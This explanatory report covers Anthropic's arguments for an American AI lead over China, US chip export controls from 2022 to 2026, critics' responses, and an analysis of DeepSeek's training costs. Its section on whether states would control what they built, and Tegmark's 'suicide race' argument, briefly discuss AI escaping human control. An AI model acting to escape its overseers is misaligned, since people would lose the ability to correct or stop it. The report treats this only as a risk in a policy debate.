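# Anthropic's China posture and its national-security framing of AI competition

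## Background on Anthropic, AI chips and US export controls

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude AI models. Since late 2024 its leaders have argued that the United States and other democracies must stay ahead of China in advanced AI. The company has acted on this argument by lobbying for tighter limits on AI chip sales to China, refusing customers under the control of China and other adversary states, and publishing accusations that Chinese and other state-linked groups have misused or copied Claude. Supporters regard these actions as prudent because the technology has military uses, while critics regard them as commercially convenient or as contributing to an arms race.

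Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, founded the company in 2021 with Daniela Amodei and other former staff of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. They believed that powerful AI was probably coming whoever built it, so developers who took its dangers seriously ought to be among those building the most capable models, known as frontier models. Anthropic now sells Claude to businesses, consumers and US government agencies. By December 2025 it was the fourth most valuable private company in the world, according to Senate testimony by its head of national security (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

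### Why chips matter

"Compute" means the advanced chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the processing those chips supply. An ordinary processor works through tasks a few at a time. AI chips perform enormous numbers of calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic of large models, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains. Training a model takes thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes more of them, because every answer uses some processing. A country short of chips therefore has trouble building the best models and serving them to many people. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, adds that researchers also need chips for the experiments they run to find better algorithms.

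American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the best AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. China has spent heavily on its own chip industry, but export restrictions keep it from buying the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Chinese firms also cannot yet make large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor.

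In December 2025, Chhabra estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American output was perhaps a hundred times China's. In May 2026, Anthropic cited an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce 4 percent as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic was lobbying for controls when it published both estimates. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026) also places Chinese suppliers well behind Nvidia, so the direction of the gap is not in much doubt. Such figures compare new production and leave out the foreign chips that Chinese companies already own, rent abroad or smuggle in.

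### Distillation and open-weight models

A developer with few chips can reduce how many it needs by distilling someone else's model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For example, a company could send a strong model 100,000 mathematics problems and train a smaller model to reproduce the worked solutions. The smaller model picks up much of the skill at a fraction of the original cost. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic calls it "illicit distillation" or a "distillation attack" when a company distills a rival's model in breach of the rival's terms. Limits on chip sales do not prevent this, because the company needs only the rival model's answers.

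An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available for anyone to download and run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model this way in January 2025, so users can run it on their own machines without sending requests to DeepSeek. Claude, by contrast, is available only through services that Anthropic or its partners operate, and Anthropic can cut off a customer's access. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and users with some technical skill can remove its safeguards.

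### The US controls on chips, 2022 to 2026

Export controls are US rules that ban the sale of certain chips and chipmaking equipment to listed countries or require a licence for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the chip rules. It also announces in advance whether it will give licence applications "case-by-case review" or apply a "presumption of denial", under which it rejects nearly all of them.

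The bureau rates chips by "total processing performance", the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800.

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration began to require licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule applied to chips that scored 4,800 or more on a measure of processing power and could exchange data with other chips above a set speed. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power of the originals but cut the connection speed below the limit.

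In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection-speed condition, which stopped sales of the A800 and H800. It also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, scored only about 2,400 but had faster memory than the H100. Memory speed often matters more than processing power when a model is answering users, so the H20 was better for running models than its score implied.

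The AI Diffusion Rule, issued by the Biden administration in its last days in January 2025, went much further. It required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with close allies in the most favoured tier and most other countries under quotas, and it controlled the weights of the strongest closed models. The general compliance date was May 15, 2025, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025), but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

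Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and assured Nvidia three months later that it could resume them. Attention then moved to stronger chips, namely the H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory) and the next generation, Blackwell. President Trump discussed chip sales, but not Blackwell, with President Xi Jinping in October 2025. On December 2 Chhabra urged senators to resist exports of H200-class chips. Days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States.

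The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the details on January 15, 2026, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule moved chips scoring below 21,000, with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within those limits, but Blackwell does not. An exporter has to certify that the exports will not make American customers wait longer for chips, and that total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of the product's American sales. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they go to China, so chips from Taiwan pass through American customs, where the 25 percent charge applies as a tariff. The presumption of denial remained for Chinese companies' operations outside China, and Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)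 guidance in May confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still covered them.

According to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. By then the obstacle was largely Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under import licences that China granted case by case, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. It then stopped, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong at the time, awaiting Beijing's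 approval, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and it deals with renting. Until then a Chinese company could use restricted chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre without any chip crossing China's border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out how it works:

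- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, supplying companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of total processing performance. At about 15,800 points each, that is roughly 760 H200s.
- Data centres that already supply more than this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a licence as well, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.
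- Most of the Diffusion Rule is formally gone.

At the start of December 2026, the H200 is still eligible for an export licence, but Nvidia is not shipping it to China and forecasts no revenue from data-centre chips there. Trump said on November 29 that he did not want China to have Blackwell. Restricted chips still reach China. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded this to senators on December 3. The industry analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth in *No Red Flags*.

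### The main Chinese developers

Five Chinese developers come up most often in comparisons with American models. All five have released open-weight models.

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023. It trained V3, the model underlying R1, on H800s, the chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 rule.
- Qwen is the model family of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group. Alibaba is also one of the ten Chinese companies with American approval to buy H200s.
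- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up from 2023, makes the Kimi models.
- MiniMax, in Shanghai, dates from 2021 and makes language and video models as well as consumer apps, among them the companion chatbot Talkie.
- Zhipu, which researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing started in 2019, makes the GLM models and uses the name Z.ai abroad. In January 2025 the Commerce Department placed it on the Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it American technology.

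ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent also build models, and both have American approval to buy H200s.

### Anthropic's main steps, October 2024 to November 2026

In the table, an "unsupported region" is a country or territory where Anthropic does not sell its services, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei proposes an "entente strategy": a coalition of democracies gains a lead in AI, uses it for military advantage, and shares the benefits with states that join on its terms |
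| January 2025 | After the release of DeepSeek's R1, Amodei publishes an essay defending export controls |
| March 2025 | Anthropic asks the White House for tighter chip controls in its coming AI plan |
| April 2025 | Anthropic backs the Diffusion Rule and suggests changes to strengthen it |
| September 2025 | Anthropic bars companies that are majority-owned by entities headquartered in China or another unsupported region |
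| November 2025 | Anthropic attributes a hacking campaign that used Claude to a Chinese state-sponsored group |
| December 2025 | Chhabra urges senators to keep H200-class chips from China |
| January 2026 | Amodei publishes a long essay on the risks of powerful AI, including its use by autocracies |
| February 2026 | Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of illicit distillation |
| May 2026 | Anthropic calls for policies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028 |
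| November 2026 | Amodei renews the case for "pacing": deliberately slowing gains in AI capability without halting development |

The evidence on whether these steps make sense comes from people with unequal access and different interests. Amodei's forecast of training costs is an executive's extrapolation that can be checked against later models. The lobbying record consists mostly of Anthropic's own submissions and testimony. Anthropic's reports of misuse and copying rely on Claude's usage logs, which outsiders cannot inspect. Government officials, research groups and industry analysts count chips and measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, has run safety tests on Chinese models. Journalists supply much of what the public knows about Anthropic's commercial conduct, and academics have studied how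 talk of an AI race affects the states that engage in it.

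## The argument that democracies must lead in AI

Anthropic's case for an American lead appears most fully in four essays by Amodei and in the company's 2028 paper, all from the period between October 2024 and June 2026. Details changed along the way, but the argument has six steady premises:

1. Within a few years, developers will probably build AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. Amodei calls this "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".
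2. Powerful AI will be the main source of military and economic power, so a country well behind will be unable to defend itself.
3. Powerful AI will also let an autocracy repress its people without needing many of them to cooperate, which could make its rule permanent.
4. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) runs the autocracy most likely to build it.
5. Chips largely decide who builds it first, and democracies can keep enough of them from China for several years.
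6. A lead from those years may last, because AI speeds up work on its successors. Even a temporary lead buys time for safety work and strength in bargaining.

Amodei concludes that democracies should deny China advanced chips, build a lead, and use it to set the terms on which the world gets powerful AI.

### From the entente to the two worlds

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, is mostly about the good AI could do in medicine and in poor countries, but its section on peace is gloomier. Amodei saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy, since it makes propaganda and surveillance easier, and he thought democracies would have to fight for that outcome.

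Amodei's best guess at a method was the "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, which he called the stick. As the carrot, it would share AI's benefits with countries that backed its efforts to promote democracy. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology.

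As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would grow isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same bargain. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He credited the outline to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation, and named no adversary in the passage.

Three months later, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei named China and argued that the outcome depended mostly on how many chips it could get. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would take millions of chips to build. American companies would have them, and if China did too, the world would be "bipolar". Amodei did not trust that balance to hold, because China could put more talent, money and attention into military uses and had a large industrial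 base. If China did not have the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and the United States and its allies might take a long-lasting lead.

In a footnote, he added that the aim was to prevent military dominance, and that China should still enjoy AI's benefits in science and medicine. He did not explain how those benefits would reach a country that could not buy the chips or Anthropic's models.

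A year later, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* gave the fullest account of his fears. Dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Amodei listed four tools that could end this dependence: armed drone swarms that need no human operators, surveillance that reads all of a country's communications, propaganda from AI agents that know each citizen personally, and AI advice on strategy, which he called a "virtual Bismarck".

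He also answered three objections:

- **Nuclear weapons would deter an AI-armed conqueror.** Amodei was not confident of this. Powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, attack the satellites that detect launches, or take a country over through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment at which to retaliate.
- **Defences will improve along with attacks.** He replied that only a country with comparably powerful AI could mount those defences, so the objection comes back to who has the AI.
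- **Several AI powers could balance one another.** Each could still repress its own population, he argued, and the world might settle into autocratic blocs like those in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic turned these ideas into a policy paper on May 14, 2026. Trump was visiting China that day and Congress was debating chip controls, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out. The paper describes two versions of 2028, one in which American policymakers act against chip smuggling, Chinese use of overseas data centres, and distillation, and one in which they do not.

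| | Policymakers act | Policymakers do not act |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | American models lead by 12 to 24 months, and the gap is growing | Chinese models trail by a few months |
| Use at home | American companies and agencies adopt AI quickly | Beijing adopts slightly weaker models faster and more widely |
| Sales abroad | China's AI firms sell mainly to a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
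| Cyber security | Democracies use better AI to close off Chinese intrusions | Chinese military hackers get into more critical infrastructure |

In the first scenario, American companies would release AI capabilities in 2028 that China would not have until 2029 or 2030. Partners would move toward the leader, and the larger coalition and market for American AI would strengthen the lead.

Anthropic objected to calling AI competition a race, because a race has a finish line and the company expected a continuing contest, though its paper also uses the phrase "a race for compute". It divided the contest into four fronts: the intelligence of the best models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and "resilience", meaning political stability during the economic upheaval. It put intelligence first and deferred discussion of resilience.

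Anthropic also wrote that its concern was the CCP and that it respected the Chinese people and China's AI researchers. Amodei had made the same distinction in January 2026, arguing that Chinese citizens were the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression.

Anthropic also argued in the paper that with Chinese rivals close behind, companies would rush their releases and skimp on testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It said talks with Beijing on AI safety had the best prospects when the United States was far ahead, but cited no past negotiation to support this.

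Anthropic warned that China might overtake America, but its detailed pessimistic scenario is milder, with American models still a few months ahead. In May 2026 Anthropic said the actual American lead was "at least several months". The scenario therefore describes a gap in models close to the existing one, combined with faster Chinese adoption and cheap Chinese exports.

### Whether a temporary lead would last

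Amodei has come to put more weight on AI's ability to speed up its own development. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he expected AI to help build better AI, but thought the effect would be smaller than people might imagine because factors other than intelligence would limit it. By January 2026, much of his argument relied on this feedback. Each generation of AI would help design the next, so others might struggle to catch up with the leader.

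In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) modelled the conditions under which that happens. The model tracks the gaps between a leading economy and a follower in AI quality, AI adoption, hardware and, in some versions, capital. Better AI encourages wider use, which yields experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. The spread of technology to the follower and the time the leader needs to build up capital work against these loops.

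Sytsma ran thousands of simulations across wide ranges of assumptions and found two robust patterns, one in which the follower caught up and one in which even a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance. AI that rapidly improves itself was enough to produce dominance, but wide use and reinvestment could also produce it on their own. A follower could delay or avoid this slower kind of dominance, especially by acting while the gap was small.

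These results support Amodei's claim that a lead might become durable, but they leave open whether it would. They also give China a reason to respond early and the United States a reason to press its advantage early. Sytsma assumed that AI can fully replace human labour and that its owners keep control of it, so the model cannot show what a lead would be worth if they lost control.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) described a more dramatic version, in which ever-accelerating growth gives one country over 99 percent of world output. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly what Amodei means by powerful AI.) In a summary published with the paper by the research organisation Forethought (2025), Davidson called the ideas speculative and the conclusions lightly held.

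A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought leaks would stop once AIs did the research, because no human would know the secrets. The commenter thought a lead of years would then certainly be enough, and a lead of months might be, as long as nobody attacked the leader or imposed a severe embargo. Anthropic's target of a 12 to 24 month lead is near the boundary between months and years.

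Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks Anthropic overestimates how quickly AI will change military power. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a 2026 issue of the newsletter ChinAI, Ding disputed Anthropic's statement that a regime could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding's historical research covers more than ten general-purpose technologies, all of which spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding also noted that Amodei's 2025 forecast of transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 had become 2028 in Anthropic's new paper. If the effects on national power are ten years away, chip controls look less attractive, because China has time to build a chip industry that is immune to them.

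A reader replied to Ding that the analysis barely considered AI improving itself, and events in software support that objection. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. But Ding concluded from the same case that many of the browser's systems had already been fairly well hardened. The speed at which a software team repairs its own code is also weak evidence of how fast an army can reorganise.

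In a January 2026 footnote, Amodei wrote that denying China chips could slow it by a few years at most, because it would eventually make its own. The argument for a durable lead therefore depends on powerful AI arriving within those years and the resulting advantage compounding, since the chip advantage may be gone if it arrives later. Amodei answered that he would oppose chip sales even on a longer timeline, because China is determined to build its own industry and American chips would only help it in the meantime. That is a reason to keep the controls, but it does not show that the lead would last.

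### A lead in what?

The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic describes is based on comparing the best model in each country. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, questioned that measure in *The Race to What?* (2026). He pointed out that the United States could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. An advantage matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by enabling a cyberattack that the victim can neither detect nor recover from. Bauschard would ask whether any supposed lead works outside a benchmark, defeats the other side's countermeasures, and survives the next model release. Besides AI, drones require minerals, factories, energy and trained units. Bauschard still agreed with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop, and that democracies need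 enough capability to deter attack.

Amodei answers that intelligence on this scale would produce the other things. In June 2026 he imagined 100 million AI geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, and so on. He wrote that a country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But the Marines' advantage came from factories and shipping as well as from knowledge, so Amodei's comparison assumes the step that Bauschard questions.

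In the 2028 paper, Anthropic conceded that China could make up for weaker models by using them faster and more widely. Amodei's argument about a bipolar world also relies on China's industrial strength, since he expected China to come out ahead if the two countries' models were equal. But if industrial strength matters that much, it should also offset some of an American lead in models, and Anthropic has not estimated how much.

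Ding doubts that China has this strength. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate and, according to Ding's forthcoming research, China shares technology, facilities and staff between its civilian and military sectors much less efficiently than the United States. On that evidence, Chinese models as good as American ones would threaten the United States less than Amodei supposed.

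### Whether states would control what they built

Amodei also warns that AI could escape human control. Bauschard saw a contradiction between this warning and Amodei's discussion of China, which treats the same systems as tools that governments control. Bauschard asked why, if AI is strong enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances, we should assume that the United States would still control it.

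Max Tegmark, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had built a whole reply to the entente on this question. In an arms race, wrote Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, the winner ends up better off than the loser. In a "suicide race", both sides lose if either one finishes. Tegmark put the entente in the second category by the following steps:

- The strategy requires democracies to scale up quickly, and China will respond by doing the same.
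- Both sides will then cut corners on safety.
- Researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.
- The first side to finish will therefore probably lose control, at everyone's expense.

Tegmark proposed that countries go ahead at full speed with "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that do specific jobs. Developers of AGI would have to wait until they could give quantitative guarantees of safety, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do. The United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they already do for medicines and aircraft, and could later press other countries to follow.

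In a later essay that Bauschard quotes, Amodei argued that Chinese projects would either run into the dangers of uncontrolled AI or avoid them and be able to dominate democracies militarily. Both outcomes are bad, so his argument does not depend on AI staying obedient. The same reasoning applies to American projects, but Amodei distinguishes the two cases because he believes American companies are more careful.

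He also doubted that anyone could carry out a plan like Tegmark's. In January 2026 he wrote that authoritarian countries would continue if democracies stopped, and that he saw no way to enforce an agreement. He preferred to slow China by withholding chips, which would give democracies time to develop AI more carefully.

This gives the lead two competing uses. Developers who spend twelve months of it on safety can't also use those months as a military or diplomatic advantage. They could have both only if the lead grew faster than they used it up, as it does in Anthropic's optimistic scenario, where AI helps build its successors. But in June 2026 Amodei listed automated AI research among the four dangers he wanted independent testers to check for, because it could speed up the others.

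It is also uncertain whether a big lead makes developers safer. Ding cites a theoretical model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues, in which adding competitors increases the danger under some conditions and reduces it under others. Ding adds that chip controls make cooperation with China harder, and that this drawback would grow if governments came to rely on checks inside the chips to verify agreements.

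One commenter on Tegmark's essay thought the dispute came down to whether people fear losing control of AI more than lasting authoritarianism. The commenter put Amodei's odds of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and guessed that he would put the odds of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone with those odds could reasonably accept some risk from haste, but Tegmark could not, because he thought haste would probably lead to loss of control.

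### Whether democracies would use a lead well

The argument also relies on a moral difference between the two sides. A critic in Current Affairs called Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic", with good democracies on one side and bad autocracies on the other. The critic objected in particular to strengthening an American military under a president who had just invaded another country. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important* favored an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one if forced to choose, but denied that these were the only options. Ding made a similar complaint about the 2028 paper, arguing that a China that keeps pace in AI does not automatically spread repression abroad, just as the internet did not automatically spread democracy.

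Amodei has addressed the risk that democracies will abuse AI more directly than his critics acknowledge. He ranked the CCP first among the actors most likely to abuse AI for power, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies fourth. He compared arming democracies with AI to having an immune system, which is necessary but can attack the body. He would therefore forbid democratic governments from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own people.

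In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) supported the chip controls but objected to the "aggressively adversarial framing". He thought the United States was the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. He also warned that powerful AI could end governments' need for their citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, in the leading country as much as anywhere. A ban on surveillance would not solve this problem. Amodei makes a related point in his own essay, warning that democracy may fail if people lose their economic leverage. A country could then win the AI competition and no longer be the kind of democracy that justified its lead.

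### Whether a coalition can govern a global risk

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recast the entente as a coalition with six tasks. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment while denying them to adversaries, coordinate rules on AI's dangers, spread AI's economic benefits, defend one another, reject AI-powered repression, and cooperate on unemployment and other economic shocks.

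Amodei no longer required, as he had in 2024, that countries joining the coalition support a campaign to promote democracy, but they would have to meet its standards, including safeguards against repression. Democracies would join first and less closely aligned countries later, and Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually belong. The coalition would also make staying outside steadily less attractive. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the plan as Cold War logic applied to AI.

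In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, Jordan Ryan (2026) welcomed Amodei's call for binding regulation but thought a closed coalition was the wrong body to handle worldwide dangers. A biological weapon or an uncontrollable AI would harm people inside and outside the coalition. Ryan argued that controlling such risks requires verification, which depends on access to the places where the risks arise, and legitimacy, which depends on the countries expected to obey the rules having helped to write them. Amodei often compares AI with nuclear weapons, but the nuclear age also produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which their founders meant for rivals as well as friends. Ryan proposed a United Nations process on verification, a central role for the countries most exposed to biological and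 cyber attack, and a body with authority beyond any one coalition to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems.

Ryan acknowledged that the main difficulty is inspecting biological and cyber activity. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of checks for the Biological Weapons Convention, abandoning a decade of negotiation. Ryan took this as a reason to start designing inspections early.

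Amodei's coalition could set rules for its members' models and restrict their chip exports, but it would have no inspectors in Chinese laboratories and no authority over the open-weight models that Chinese companies release. Ryan's body could in principle cover both, but only if Washington and Beijing agreed to admit it. To bring in reluctant countries, Amodei relies on the disadvantages of being excluded, and Ryan on the offer of a share in writing the rules. Neither explains what would persuade Beijing to open its laboratories.

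## Amodei's cost calculation after DeepSeek's releases

In the winter of 2024–25, DeepSeek seemed to keep up in AI with few chips and at a very low reported cost, which challenged the idea that the country with the most chips builds the best AI. In his January 29, 2025 reply, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that the cost was roughly what anyone following the field should have expected.

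### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024 after training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rates it about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though slightly behind Sonnet on software engineering. Much of the saving came from a "mixture of experts" design, in which V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. V3 also compresses the key-value cache, the working memory in which a model stores the conversation so far.

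Training on 2,048 H800 chips took a little under two months. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million, and noted that this left out earlier research and trial runs.

R1 followed on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek added reinforcement learning to V3's base model, a process in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever produced good answers. R1 reasons at length before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 does, but it also shows users the reasoning, which Amodei suspected explained much of the attention it got.

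On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent, wiping out $589 billion of its market value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Investors worried that if a model this good cost $6 million, the industry had planned for far more chips than it needed. The same reasoning made chip controls look pointless.

### Three reasons costs move

Amodei explained the economics of training through three processes.

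Under scaling laws, more training produces steadily better results. In Amodei's illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent.

The curve also shifts as developers find better methods and buy better chips. An idea that doubles efficiency lets a developer reach 40 percent for $5 million instead of $10 million. Developers often find improvements of 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. A 2020 paper by Amodei's team estimated the gain from better algorithms at 1.68x a year. He guessed that the total, including hardware and engineering, had reached about 4x a year.

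Developers also occasionally discover a new kind of training to scale. From 2020 to 2023 they mostly scaled pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In 2024 they began to add reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Spending on this second stage was still so small that raising it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so for a while several companies could make good reasoning models cheaply.

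### Was V3 unusually cheap?

Amodei wrote that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, far less than the billions that people were comparing with DeepSeek's $6 million. Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before his essay, and DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, so V3 was 7 to 10 months newer.

If costs fall 4x a year, a model that much newer should cost 2 to 3 times less for the same quality. Amodei also judged V3 about 2x weaker than Sonnet on the scaling curve, which he thought was generous to DeepSeek. A model of V3's quality would therefore have cost half as much as Sonnet even before any fall in costs. He multiplied a full year's 4x fall in costs by this 2x difference and concluded that a model about 8 times cheaper would be "on trend".

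He did not give Sonnet's exact cost, but the reported $5.576 million shows what it would have to be for V3 to beat the trend:

| Age gap between the models | Expected fall in cost at 4x a year | With a further 2x for lower quality | V3 beats the trend if Sonnet cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.2x | 4.5x | $25 million |
| 10 months | 3.2x | 6.3x | $35 million |
| 12 months | 4x | 8x | $45 million |

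A cost of "a few" tens of millions of dollars could fall on either side of these thresholds. Amodei's published numbers therefore don't justify a verdict as firm as his claim that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that," especially for the 7-to-10-month gap he cited. His broader claim holds up better, because even if Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was only 9 times cheaper, not the hundreds of times cheaper that a comparison with billions implies.

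The 4x rate was also a guess, though not an unusual one. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) also cited estimates of 4x a year in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, and expected costs to fall another 5x by the end of 2025.

Amodei accepted DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million, though he noted that outsiders could check V3's size but not how many tokens DeepSeek had used to train it. The figures looked plausible in a later check. The scaling formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of V3's design, against the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. They also suggest an ideal training set of 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion reported. The predicted cost is further off, at $2.9 million against $5.6 million, because the formulas assume cheaper processing. The check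 relies on DeepSeek's description of its own model, so it shows only that the account is consistent.

### One training run and a whole company

The $6 million is what it would cost to rent the chips for one successful run. DeepSeek did not rent them, as DatacenterDynamics pointed out, and it did other runs before the final one. Patel and colleagues compared treating the figure as the total cost to mistaking one line of a product's bill of materials for the price of the whole product. The figure also leaves out development work, such as the compressed cache, one of DeepSeek's main innovations, which took a team several months to develop.

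Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's "Hopper" chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. They put the cost at about $1.6 billion for servers, plus $944 million to run them. Amodei had used the same estimate of the number of chips and priced them at about $1 billion. He put DeepSeek's chip supply within a factor of two or three of the big American developers' and concluded that its total spending was "not vastly different" from theirs.

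V3's training run used about 4 percent of those 50,000 chips. However, the total is an outside estimate that DeepSeek has never confirmed, and High-Flyer used some of the chips for trading. The total also includes H20s, which are much less useful for training, and Amodei had to correct interviews in which he had called all 50,000 chips H100s. Even so, High-Flyer had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s in 2021, before any export restrictions, so the popular view of DeepSeek as a start-up with little money was wrong.

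### Why he thought cheaper training made controls matter more

Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". He argued that when a method halves the cost of a given model, developers spend the same amount or more on a better model, because greater intelligence is worth so much. He expected American companies to adopt DeepSeek's improvements and still spend billions. Patel and colleagues also expected Western developers to copy anything DeepSeek published almost immediately, and reported that new models were already raising demand for H100s and H200s.

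From this Amodei inferred that DeepSeek's releases made chip controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". The saving alone doesn't support that inference, because if every developer gets the same 4x saving, a country with ten times as many chips still has a tenfold advantage. Amodei came closer to supplying the missing step a few days later on the podcast ChinaTalk. He said that three to five American companies could already build models at or near the frontier, that one Chinese company now could too, and that whether it kept up would depend on its getting chips on a much larger scale. On this argument, controls mattered more because China had shown that it could make good use of the chips.

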